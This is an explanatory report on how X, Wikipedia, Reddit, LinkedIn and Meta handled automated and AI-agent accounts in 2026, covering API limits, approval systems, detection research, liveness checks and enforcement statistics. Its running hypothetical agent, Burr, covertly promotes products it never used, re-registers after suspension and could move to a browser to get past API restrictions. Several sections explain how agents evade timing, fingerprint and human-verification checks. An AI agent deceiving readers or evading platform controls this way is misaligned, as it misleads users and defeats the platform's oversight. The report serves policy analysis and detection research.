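On 15 January 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting and had already revoked their API access. Most of these apps came from the cryptocurrency industry, where people called them "InfoFi", short for "information finance". According to Social Media Today, users earned tokens and perks for amplifying a project's messages on X. Kaito, one of the most popular apps, awarded points for posts about cryptocurrency and converted the points into its own token. Bier blamed the apps for a large volume of AI-generated filler and reply spam.

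X could cut off the schemes' API access without having to identify any bots. A scheme that pays for posts has to count them, and the API was the convenient way to do so. The companies running the schemes were also few and easy to identify. X took no action against the accounts that had been posting for rewards, but Bier expected them to post less "once the bots realize they are no longer being paid".

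The effect on the companies was quick. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Kaito's token fell from $0.70 to $0.55 and that its founder, Yu Hu, abandoned the points scheme in favour of a marketing service called Kaito Studio. The effect on spam is much less clear, since X was restricting replies because of the same problem less than six weeks later. Bier also described another wave of spam, according to Search Engine Journal, in which most of the accounts posted about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion deals from AI companies. X cannot stop such deals by revoking an app's key, because the money doesn't pass through an app.

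### February 2026: replies by invitation only

Since 23 February, X's API has let a program reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its changelog, presents the change as a response to spam written by language models and adds that X also limited automated mentions and quotations. According to Cubbins, a technology reporter, Bier called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots" and described this step as closing the front door.

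Burr would immediately lose its main activity, which is replying to people shopping for grinders. None of them has mentioned Burr, so every reply would fail, regardless of how few it sent or how well the model wrote them. X would not need to decide whether Burr was lying, or even whether it was a bot. Burr could still publish ordinary posts, but it would need followers for people to see them.

Because the restriction is so simple, it also blocks harmless software. Ordinal, which makes a tool for planning and publishing posts, had to tell customers that it could no longer comment on other people's posts for them unless the post's author had tagged or quoted them, even though customers may have chosen every one of those comments themselves. The restriction also blocks some replies that X's written rules allow. Under those rules, a business can announce that anyone who reposts its message will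 receive an automatic reply. But a repost neither mentions nor quotes the business, so the API would block that reply on an ordinary plan.

The limits apply to every plan developers can buy without negotiating with X, including the old Pro plan. They exempt public utility apps and Enterprise customers, who have individual agreements with X. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X advised developers to consider Enterprise if they needed uninvited replies for work such as large-scale customer service or moderation. One argument for exempting Enterprise customers is that X knows who they are and they could lose their contracts. They must also still follow the written rule against unsolicited replies. But a volunteer who runs a useful reply bot may be unable to afford an Enterprise plan. In April X went further and removed follows, likes and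 quote posts from the ordinary plans.

There appears to be no published count of reply spam before and after the change. Cubbins expected scripts that replied to popular posts to "completely fail", which is true of those that use the API on the restricted plans. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether readers now see less spam, because X's Developer Policy forbids them to use the API to measure spam on the platform, or to publish such findings, without X's written permission. Researchers can, however, apply for separate access under the EU's Digital Services Act. Social Media Today reports that Bier also announced new detection and removal measures on 22 February, so a fall in spam could have had several causes.

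### Wikipedia's approval system

English Wikipedia requires bot operators to get approval for each task before the bot starts editing, except for small tests and edits to the operator's own pages. Approval comes from the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers who have experience programming and running bots. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an applicant should be an editor in good standing who already knows the kind of work the bot will do. The request states what the bot would change and how often and how fast it would run, and any editor may comment. One editor compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need and which can be lost through bad driving.

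The group usually allows a short trial before it decides. Capping the total number of edits limits the damage a faulty bot can do when nobody is watching. In a 2008 exchange on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), an editor named Kaldari described finding one morning that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That is about eight a minute, well under the 20 a minute that the policy now treats as the normal maximum without special permission. Kaldari suggested a limit of five a minute for a bot's first 1,000 edits. Another editor replied that trials typically ended after 50 or 100 edits, so the speed was irrelevant.

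Once the group approves a task, an editor with the necessary rights gives the bot's account a "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, so volunteers can focus on checking edits by people. Unlike X's label, which alerts readers to a bot, Wikipedia's flag reduces the attention the bot's edits receive, so it would be reckless to grant one without examining the bot first. Readers of a page's history can still recognise the account, because its name normally ends in "Bot" and its user page identifies the operator.

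Many bots have a stop button. In one design, the bot checks a wiki page and stops if an editor has changed the setting there, so someone without special permissions can shut down a faulty task. This works only if the operator built the feature and the program keeps checking the page. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, editors ask an administrator to block the account. Administrators may also block an unapproved bot without prior discussion. The program keeps running on its operator's computer after a block, but editors know whom to contact, and the policy makes that person responsible for repairing the damage.

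Osei's agent, Lintel, would have little chance of approval. Its sixty articles in a week exceed the 25 or 50 pages at which editors have suggested mass creation needs permission. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has also prohibited using language models to generate article text, with narrow exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation. Osei could skip the application and make Lintel's account look like a person's, as he did in the earlier example. But under the policy, when fast editing causes errors that an attentive human would have avoided, editors do not have to prove that software was responsible. Whether or not software was involved, the editing must stop, or an administrator may block the account.

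### Reddit, LinkedIn and the messaging services

Reddit tightened its rules in stages during 2026. On 25 March its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (summarised in PPC Land, 2026). Permitted automated accounts receive an "App" label, which began to appear on their profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also planned to ask some accounts to show that a human was behind them, without requiring them to reveal that person's real-world identity.

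Reddit requires all apps to register and identify themselves. It defines an app to include traditional programs, bots, AI agents and any other account that a human doesn't operate, so the rule applies to an agent whether or not it counts as a bot. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* also requires explicit approval before anyone accesses data through the API and forbids applicants from disguising their purpose.

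In August, Reddit announced that outside apps would have to move to its own Developer Platform (The Next Web, 2026). The move is meant to reduce scraping and automated abuse, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*. Apps built for the platform run on Reddit's servers, which could let Reddit control a program as well as its account, though an operator may keep other parts of an agent elsewhere. People whose bots already worked have to register and plan a migration. Reddit also announced that it would stop supporting RSS, a simple format for subscribing to updates, and told moderators who relied on it to change their arrangements before 13 November.

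LinkedIn comes closest to a general ban on bots. Its user agreement forbids members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods to send messages, add contacts, post or comment. It allows some software through its API, but according to PostEverywhere, which sells posting software, LinkedIn publishes no rate limits, so developers cannot tell in advance how much activity is acceptable. Messaging services that welcome bots are more open about their limits. PostEverywhere lists Telegram's as roughly one message a second per chat and 20 a minute in a group. These limits protect each recipient, whereas X's posting limits count only the sender's activity.

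### Labels, approval or a ban

| Platform | Before a bot may act | What the operator reveals | Main burden on a harmless bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, ordinary plans | Registration, plus written approval for AI replies | A phone number and purpose to X; a label and a linked account to readers | A fee for each post, and no uninvited replies |
| English Wikipedia | Volunteers approve each task, usually after a trial | The operator's editing account, the task and its speed, all in public | Time spent earning trust and waiting for review |
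| Reddit | Registration, and approval to use the API | A purpose to Reddit; a label to readers | Moving to Reddit's Developer Platform |
| LinkedIn | LinkedIn's authorisation | Little or nothing, if the operator ignores the ban | No permitted route without authorisation |

An open API with labels burdens harmless operators the least. It suits bots that post weather alerts or tide tables, which people follow by choice and whose operators have no reason to hide. But a dishonest operator can leave the label off, or describe one purpose at registration and pursue another. X's registration file is still useful in that case, because X can revoke the API key and start tracing the operator from a phone number, while readers have at most the label.

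Case-by-case approval gives a platform the most useful information about a bot's operator. Wikipedia can review years of an operator's edits and watch the bot work before approving it, though it doesn't ask for proof of identity. This review takes skilled people's time, and Wikipedia has advantages that X lacks. Its editors broadly agree on what an edit is for, can inspect every change, and can undo most of them. X would need an enormous staff to examine every bot this closely, but it does use approval for narrower jobs. For example, AI programs need individual approval before they can write Community Notes, which add context to other people's posts.

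A general ban is easy to state, and the platform doesn't have to judge whether a bot is useful. It makes sense for actions that have almost no honest automated use. X's ban on automated likes is an example, since a like is supposed to mean that a person liked something. A ban on all automated accounts, however, removes disaster alerts along with spam. It also gives the operators of the remaining bots a reason to hide them, and leaves the platform with no register of those bots.

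Rules for bots are probably best based on the kind of action, and X has moved towards this. Publishing to an account's followers can stay cheap and open, with a label, but joining a stranger's conversation should require an invitation or a review. X's February restriction enforces this distinction in the API, so operators can't get around it by lying at registration. The restriction would be fairer if small operators could apply for an exception on the merits of their bots, and if it distinguished replies that people write and schedule from automated ones, although the API would need some way to tell them apart.

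### Why strict API rules can push bots into the browser

People can still reply to strangers on X's website, so the site has to accept replies that the API refuses. An operator whose bot has lost a function can drop that function, negotiate an Enterprise agreement, or have the bot use the website as a person would. The last option breaks X's rules, but it requires no per-post fee or statement of purpose.

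The last choice is easier with an agent than with a script, because an agent can adjust when a page's layout changes. An agent can also switch without a person deciding that it should. Burr could respond to a refused reply by using its browser, just as it could respond to a suspension by going to the sign-up page.

Nobody has published figures on how many operators moved to browsers after February, but some were probably more likely to move than others. Someone who has spent five years building up a tide-table account could lose it permanently by switching, and will tend to pay the fee or give up the function instead. Operators who treat accounts as disposable have less to lose. Stricter API rules may therefore reduce the total number of bots while moving some of the worst ones to the website, where X has less information about them. X stopped Kaito's rewards by revoking an app's access,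 but a bot in a browser has no developer key to revoke, so X has to recognise the account from its behaviour and then suspend it.

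## Detecting accounts that hide their automation

If an operator leaves off the bot label and runs the software through an ordinary browser, the platform has to infer automation from other evidence. It can look at the timing and volume of activity, network and device data, pointer and typing behaviour, text, links between accounts, and reports from users.

Detectors usually combine many clues into one score. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) describes Botometer, a free service from Indiana University that computed about a thousand features of a Twitter account and turned them into a number from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). Botometer had no official cut-off between humans and bots. Lowering the cut-off catches more bots but wrongly flags more people.

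### Timing and volume

Scripts often act at regular intervals, at all hours, or faster than a person could. Elmas used query volume and speed to separate people from programs in Botometer's records. The study first removed requesters that had ever made more than 500 queries in a day, which were about 2% of requesters but made 97.5% of queries. It then removed those that had made more than ten queries with a median gap under ten seconds, because nobody reads a results page that fast. The second rule removed another 76,000 requesters, about a third of the original total, so programs that make few requests may be very common. But the logs did not record which requesters were really people, so the rules' error rate is unknown.

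Reddit uses similar clues. TechSpot reports that unusually rapid posting or technical anomalies can trigger its checks on suspicious accounts.

Agents have weakened this evidence but not removed it. If Burr, the agent that promotes Ines's coffee grinders, replies only when someone asks about grinders, its timing depends on other people's posts, and six replies a day is normal for a person. The 400 likes a day from the agent on Marta's campaign account would still stand out.

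### Text and links between accounts

Platforms used to catch a lot of spam by looking for the same sentence in many places. This works much less well now that a language model can word every message differently. A platform can instead check whether a text reads as if AI wrote it. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found OpenAI's own text classifier unreliable on short texts and on languages other than English, which together make up a large share of social media posts.

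Even a perfect classifier of AI text would not identify bots, because people also publish text that a chatbot drafted for them. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, declined to restrict AI-written text across the site for a similar reason, according to PPC Land. Reddit wants to know whether a human is behind an account, and leaves rules on AI writing to individual communities. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X was testing automatic tags for AI-generated posts in November 2026. These tags do not show who or what runs the account.

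Language models can also be used to detect bots, but the results can be poor. In a pilot for *MAG-Bot* (2026), a single model classified 100 accounts from no more than 20 recent tweets each and got 56% of them correct. It caught 58% of the bots, and 76% of the accounts it flagged were bots. These figures imply that the sample held 73 bots and 27 humans, and that the model wrongly flagged 13 of the humans, or nearly half. Labeling every account a bot would have been 73% accurate, so an accuracy figure means little without the mix of bots and humans in the test. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, lists several studies that report accuracy above 98% and advises caution about them.

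Links between accounts have been more reliable evidence. A platform can check whether accounts share an inbox, a phone number or a network address, or whether they regularly promote the same posts within minutes of each other. Rewording the posts does not remove these links. When Burr opened its second account, it confirmed the registration through the shop's inbox, so a platform that recorded that inbox could connect the two accounts without reading a post. But families, offices and libraries also share network addresses, and real supporters of a cause often post together. A lone agent with one account may have no links to find. Radivojevic and colleagues cite a study of AI-written campaigns which found that imperfect classifiers could detect a campaign only when it spread a large amount of artificial content at once.

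### Devices, typing and pointers

A website receives a visitor's network address and can collect details from the browser, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. These details form a browser fingerprint. Traffic from a hosting company's address, or a fingerprint with inconsistent details, has long been a sign of a bot. However, many agents now work inside a real browser on their owner's computer and use the home internet connection, so the website receives the owner's actual address and browser fingerprint.

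Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested how much evidence remains. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and writing in a forum) and ran seven AI browsing agents through it 1,000 times each. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 recorded sessions. The researchers trained classifiers to label each session as human or as one of the seven agents.

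They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and reaches 1 when there are no errors. Classifiers using only browser fingerprints scored 0.82. They mostly confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but only because the students used different machines. If Ines ran Burr in the browser on her laptop, their fingerprints could match.

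A classifier using typing, scrolling and pointer movement reached an F1 of 0.999. People pause unevenly between keys and often press the next key before releasing the last. Some agents typed with only a few milliseconds between keys, and others entered a whole block of text into a field at once. A person's pointer moves in a continuous path across the page, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked.

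This result is impressive, but the behavioural classifier's F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. Adding browser fingerprints raised F1 back above 0.93, but the combined classifier may have been recognising the laboratory's few computers as much as the agents. The behavioural classifier also needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best performance, and the combined one needed about a minute. An agent can post a short reply sooner than that, although a platform can collect evidence over many visits.

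The human sample was also small. With the usual fifth of sessions held back for testing, the researchers had only about 109 human sessions for measuring false positives. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on those sessions, its actual false-positive rate could be nearly 3%. The sample also consisted entirely of undergraduates. Someone who dictates text produces whole phrases without pressing a key, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move a pointer, so both can resemble an agent on the features that worked best. EFF raised this problem in 2018, when it objected to a 72-hour deadline for judging suspected bots.

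Behaviour may also reveal which AI model is behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and timing of 14 models as they answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. Their classifier's F1 score ranged from 0.45 to 0.96 depending on the model, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The study assumed that the website already knew the visitor was an agent.

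The patterns depended on both the model and its harness, the program that connects it to the browser. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, although training on both recovered most of the performance. Models missing from the training data were also hard to recognise as new. A platform would therefore have to keep collecting examples as models and harnesses changed.

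### What other users notice

Readers can notice what a detector may miss, such as an account that claims to be a nurse one day and a plumber a few days later. Elmas used Botometer's logs to study which accounts people suspect of being bots. After excluding checks made by programs, Elmas had nearly 1.2 million checks of about 835,000 Twitter accounts, made between September 2020 and June 2023.

The typical account that people checked with Botometer was nearly four years old, compared with two for Twitter's active accounts in general, and had almost four times as many followers. People rarely checked the new, empty accounts that bots are often imagined to be. Names ending in a long string of digits were hardly more common among checked accounts than elsewhere. Politics, cryptocurrency and promotion were heavily over-represented, while fans of Korean pop music, who post a lot and often repeat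 themselves, were rarely checked. People may suspect accounts because of what they promote rather than how automated they seem, but Botometer's mostly English-speaking users may also have seldom come across these fans.

Suspicion was more informative when several people shared it. Elmas found 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. By August 2026, the platform had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The gap remained after adjusting for bot score, followers and political content. But platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, and 22.3% is far too low to justify removing accounts on a crowd's suspicion. Elon Musk's account drew the largest crowd, with 217 people checking it on one day in August 2022. Suspected accounts that spent most of their time replying to others had relatively low bot scores, so the combative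 strangers that crowds check may often be human.

Reddit plans to make more use of user reports, including comments that call out a suspected bot in plain language. According to PPC Land, some people fear that groups will use such accusations against people with unpopular views. Counting separate accusers helps only if different people control the accounts, because one operator with forty accounts can report a critic forty times.

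### What eight platforms did about a test bot

Radivojevic and colleagues tested whether platforms enforced their own rules. They created accounts by hand on eight services, then had a program log in through a browser and publish content made with OpenAI's models. Most of the posts said only "test". They checked the posts every two weeks from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

| Platform | What happened |
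|---|---|
| X | No action, although X bans automation outside its API |
| Facebook | Three suspensions for being a fake account; the fourth attempt succeeded |
| Instagram | Three suspensions; the fourth account succeeded |
| Threads | Access lost with each suspended Instagram account; the fourth succeeded after a phone check |
| TikTok | Repeated visual puzzles, but no action against an unlabelled video |
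| Mastodon | No action, although the bot did not disclose itself |
| Reddit | No action, but the bot broke no rule, since it posted in a private community |
| LinkedIn | No action, although LinkedIn bans bots |

The researchers' conclusion that all eight platforms had failed to detect and prevent their bots is too harsh on Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads and stopped the first three attempts on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers suspected that repeated logins had exposed those accounts. But if a company stops three accounts out of four, a person or agent can still get through by opening a fourth.

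The test shows that a single quiet bot could get onto the other platforms, but it reveals little about how they would treat a busy one. For ethical reasons, the bots did not like, follow or reply to anyone, and other users had little reason to report a post of the word "test". The posts also could not show whether platforms recognise AI-written text, because they would have looked the same if a person had written them. With one successful account on each platform, the study cannot give a detection rate.

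Radivojevic and colleagues also cite two studies of Twitter suspensions. A 2018 study by Nasim and others found 849 bots in year-old data, of which Twitter had suspended 153, or 18%. Some of the other 696 accounts may not have been bots, so 18% is not an exact measure of Twitter's success. The other study, from 2017, found that Twitter suspended simple fake followers at high rates but did not suspend more than 95% of sophisticated spambots.

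The closest recent equivalent is a test that Wang and colleagues ran on Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. They turned on both of its free controls for AI bots and sent in the seven agents. Only Manus could not finish its tasks. It was listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identifies itself. The free controls depend heavily on such declarations, so a small site that relies on them should not expect them to stop an undeclared agent. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

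### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Even a detector with low error rates can wrongly flag many people, because platforms have far more human accounts than hidden bots. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 3% are fake. Meta gave about that figure for its own accounts in late 2024, according to the analysis of AB 410 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A detector that catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of human accounts would flag 27,000 fake accounts and 9,700 human ones.

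The detector flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fakes and 9,700 of the 970,000 humans. So 26% of the 36,700 flagged accounts are human, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of humans.

Now suppose the platform is looking only for hidden AI agents, which make up 0.1% of accounts, and all other accounts belong to humans. The same detector flags 900 of the 1,000 agents and 9,990 of the 999,000 humans, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are human. Automatically suspending every flagged account would remove about eleven people for every agent.

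In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that the platform is looking for, *d* is the share of those that it catches and *f* is the share of humans that it wrongly flags, the human share of flagged accounts is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*, so catching more agents barely helps. For humans to make up only 1% of the flagged accounts in the agent example, the detector can wrongly flag at most about one human in 110,000. In the example with 3% fakes, the limit is one in 3,600. A test with 109 human sessions, or even 10,000, is too small to show that a detector meets the limit in the agent example.

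Requiring two kinds of evidence would greatly reduce false flags if their errors were unrelated. Among 1,000 agents and about a million humans, two detectors that each catch 90% of agents and wrongly flag 1% of humans would together flag 810 agents and about 100 humans. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same people. Someone who uses a privacy network and dictates posts may fail both a network test and a typing test. Error rates can also jump suddenly. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), X confirmed that a bug in its spam filter had falsely flagged accounts for about 12 hours.

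Reviewing all 10,890 flagged accounts in the agent example would take staff about 900 hours at five minutes each, and people are not good at recognising bots either. It makes more sense for a platform to match its response to the strength of the evidence. On moderate evidence, it can slow an account down or hide its replies from strangers, because both are easy to reverse. It should suspend accounts automatically only after measuring the detector's errors on its own users, for example by having staff investigate a random sample of flagged accounts in depth. In other cases, it can ask the account holder for more evidence.

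### Asking for proof of a person

X introduced a test of this kind in October 2026. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X's announcement that it may test accounts flagged for "unusual or automated-looking activity". *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that account holders can send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. X also planned to let them wave a hand in front of the camera.

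X calls this a liveness check. Liveness detection is meant to establish that a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically at the sensor and not, for example, to a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). Meta also uses selfies for a Facebook badge that it launched in July 2026 in response to scammers who use generative AI (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*).

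Reddit announced a comparable test in March 2026, also only for accounts that look automated. The test started with Face ID and passkeys, and accounts that fail it may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key, and using one normally takes a physical action such as a touch. Reddit was also considering World ID, a service that scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb. World ID is a form of proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who.

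| Test | What a pass supports | Cost to privacy | Who may be unable to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID or Touch ID | Someone whom the device recognises was there | Low, because the face or fingerprint data stays on the device | People without such a device, or whose face or fingers it cannot read |
| Passkey | Someone probably performed a physical action | Low, because it carries no name | People without a suitable device |
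| Selfie video | A living face was in front of a camera | High, because the person sends a recording of their face | People without a camera, or who cannot follow the prompts |
| World ID | A distinct person had enrolled | The person must trust an outside company with a scan, but the platform needs no name | People who cannot reach an Orb or will not use one |
| Government ID | A named person holds the document | High, because someone has to check the document | People without valid documents |

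In an interview covered by Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Huffman called Face ID or Touch ID the "most lightweight" method. But one person can take the same test for any number of accounts. PPC Land makes this point about passkeys, which do not show whether several accounts belong to the same person. World ID could in principle support a limit on accounts per person. Reddit says it will use government documents only where the law requires them, as in Britain and Australia, and intends never to receive the identity information itself. Some users said they would leave Reddit if it made any identity check compulsory.

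A selfie video is a serious demand on someone who posts under a pseudonym. A woman who writes anonymously about her employer may have kept her name from X for years, and then has to send it a video of her face because a detector made a mistake. Face ID is much less intrusive, and X lets flagged users choose between the methods, which makes its check easier to accept, at least for people whose phones support Face ID.

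Dictation or keyboard navigation may make disabled users more likely to be flagged, and the test may then ask for something they cannot do. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* describes a selfie check that requires a mobile device with a camera. The person has to perform an action on request and then bring their face back to the centre of the picture. After two failed attempts, they must wait 30 days. The check could be very hard for someone who is blind or has limited control of their head, and asking for a hand wave excludes some other people. Any platform that uses these tests needs another route, such as staff review, for people who cannot complete them.

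How well a test corrects the detector's mistakes depends on who fails it. Suppose 5% of the wrongly flagged people fail or give up, and half the operators of flagged automated accounts pass by taking the test themselves. In the example with 3% fakes, the platform would then restrict 13,500 fakes and 485 people. In the agent example, it would restrict 450 agents and about 500 people. The test would spare most of the wrongly flagged people, but more than half of the accounts restricted in the agent example would still belong to them.

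Operators can pass because the test shows only that a person was present once, not that a person writes the posts. If X flagged Burr, the agent could tell Ines that the account needed attention. She would look into her phone for a few seconds and honestly prove that she is human, and Burr could go back to recommending grinders it had never bought. Marta would pass too, although her agent writes four-fifths of her posts. Testing accounts more often would take more of Ines's time, but it would also take more time from everyone who was wrongly flagged.

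The tests are more useful against operators with many accounts. If each test takes a minute, someone with 10,000 flagged accounts would need about 167 hours to take them all, and would have to repeat them whenever the platform asked.

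## Suspending accounts at scale and reading the enforcement figures

In late July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts in one sweep. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, then spent a day posting about the fight with the spammers behind them. Platforms rarely describe a purge in such detail, but Bier still left out most of what an outsider would need to evaluate the purge.

### X's purge of July 2026

Bier's first post announced that X had found and removed accounts "automating replies using chatbots". Bier said that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" ran counter to X's mission, an objection that applied whatever the replies contained. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quoted the post as news on 25 July, which dates the post.

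Claims that the July purge happened in April probably confuse it with an earlier one. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reported on 9 April that a wave of suspensions had begun around 3 April, and that users had noticed follower counts dropping and familiar accounts vanishing from about 5 April. Bier then said that X was suspending 208 bots a minute and that the rate was rising. At 208 a minute, X would suspend 42,000 accounts in under three and a half hours, so the July purge was fairly small by X's own standards.

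The 42,000 accounts were replying automatically five months after X's API had stopped accepting uninvited replies from ordinary plans. Many had probably switched to replying through the website or some other route, though X did not say which.

The spammers hoped for paid promotion deals from AI companies. The next day Bier added that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated but gave no data, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. If that was their motive, suspending the accounts was sensible because it removes the audience that AI companies would pay to reach.

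Bier then announced that X had contained the attack and that feeds would improve within 6 to 12 hours. When a user warned that some spammers were using Grok, X's AI model, to write replies, Bier answered that X had blocked that method the day before. One operator had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one.

X now takes 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, according to Bier, whereas the same problem would have lasted for months at Twitter. If X had responded that quickly to all 40 methods, the operator would have had a working method for 20 to 30 days out of about 180. That would meaningfully reduce spam, but the operator still had enough reason to try again after the 40th method.

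All of this comes from X. Bier did not publish the number of automated replies before and after the purge, and one user quoted by The News International felt there were "millions more left". The only evidence about mistakes comes from one user who said X had flagged them as spam and restored their account about 12 hours after they requested a review.

### The network of 200,000 accounts

In August, X reported a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and headlines linked it to opposition to AI data centres. Only about 200 of the accounts, or one in a thousand, had posted on that subject. Those accounts claimed that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid, and they shared AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich.

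X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had posted. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X also gave no details about who ran the network, what connected it to China or how many people saw its posts. X published some sample posts but no list of accounts, so outsiders could not check the total.

X may not have suspended all 200,000 accounts. It said that it had "identified" them and that it suspends accounts that break its Authenticity policy. The second statement describes a general practice, and X gave no number of suspensions, though TechRadar took the wording to mean that the accounts were gone.

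The evidence about the 200 is better. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reports that X's samples included illustrations from an OpenAI report published in June. OpenAI had found ChatGPT users, probably in China, producing material against data centres. According to TechRadar, the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for answers in English and used VPNs to get around restrictions. X and OpenAI had each seen part of the same campaign, and the matching illustrations connected the two parts.

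That match is not evidence about the remaining accounts, or about whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. X itself called the debate legitimate, and Engadget cites a Goldman Sachs figure that electricity prices rose 6.9% in the year to February 2026. Many real people make the same complaint about their bills. A better way to assess the campaign's influence on that debate is to start from 200 accounts and ask how many people saw their posts. The figure of 200,000 is more useful for showing how many accounts a single network can hold before X notices it.

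### What a removal count measures

Meta's figures for Facebook are far larger and go back further. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the company acted on 1.4 billion fake accounts and estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake at any given time. In May 2026, Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it had acted on about 1.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Fake Facebook accounts Meta acted on | Meta's estimate of prevalence |
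|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.4 billion | about 3% |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | about 4% |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | about 4% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | about 5% |

Prevalence is the share of active accounts that are fake at a given time, while the removal count is the number of fake accounts taken down over a period. In 2019 Facebook removed 6.5 billion fake accounts, 2.7 times its number of monthly users, according to an analysis by the trade body VAB that PPC Land covered. Removals can exceed users because most fake accounts don't last long. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the company often detects them within minutes of their creation.

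If the numbers are steady, the two measures are related in a simple way:

fake accounts present = new fake accounts per day × average days before removal.

A platform can report far more removals than another and still have fewer fake accounts at any moment. If 100,000 fake accounts appear on one platform each day and it removes each after an hour on average, it has about 4,200 at any moment and reports 9 million removals in a 90-day quarter. If only 1,000 appear each day on a second platform of the same size but they last 60 days, it reports 90,000 removals, a hundredth as many, yet has 60,000 fake accounts at any moment, about 14 times as many.

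Removals can therefore rise because the platform has become better at finding fakes, because people are creating more of them, or because the same people are registering again after each suspension. If a platform suspends Burr, the agent that promotes Ines's coffee grinders, once a day, and Burr opens a new account each time, the platform can report 90 removals after a quarter, even though they all involve one agent that is still posting.

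Prevalence, the share of fakes remaining, helps to separate these explanations. Meta's removals rose by 59% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Better detection alone should have lowered prevalence, but Meta's estimate rose from 4% to 5%. More attempts to create accounts, or more persistent attempts, would more easily explain both changes. The evidence is weak, because Meta rounds prevalence to whole percentages and the basis of the estimates may differ. Meta (2026), in a report under the EU's disinformation code, gives the 2025 figures as a share of daily active people, whereas the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the 3% for 2024 as a share of accounts.

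Removals of fake accounts halved between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, while their estimated prevalence rose. Social Media Today noted the drop alongside a broader decline in Meta's enforcement in 2025. Weaker enforcement would produce this pattern, but so would a few long-lasting fake accounts replacing many short-lived ones.

Removal counts also depend on when the platform starts counting. Meta leaves out the millions of attempts it blocks each day during registration. If it learned to block an account at sign-up instead of removing it two minutes later, its removal count would fall even though its defences had improved. TikTok's American company publishes both figures. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company removed 14.6 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and prevented the creation of another 64.8 million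 spam accounts. Its total is therefore 14.6 million or 79.4 million, depending on whether blocked accounts are included. Both figures had risen, and Hutchinson could not tell whether more spammers were targeting TikTok or it had become better at catching them.

Meta also says that its automated systems found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on in late 2025 before any user reported them. This proactive rate is a share of the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't measure how many Meta missed. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts go unnoticed for a year, while Meta's software finds 999 others and a user reports one more. The proactive rate is 99.9%, but Meta has caught only half of the fakes. The rate will also be high whenever software deletes most fake accounts within minutes of their creation, before users have had time to come across them.

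### Fake, spam, inauthentic and automated

The California committee wrote that Meta had acted against 1.4 billion accounts "that they determined to be bots", but Meta had determined that the accounts were fake. Meta counts as fake any account created to break its rules and any personal profile that represents a business, an organisation or something non-human, such as a pet. Its total can therefore include accounts that people run by hand.

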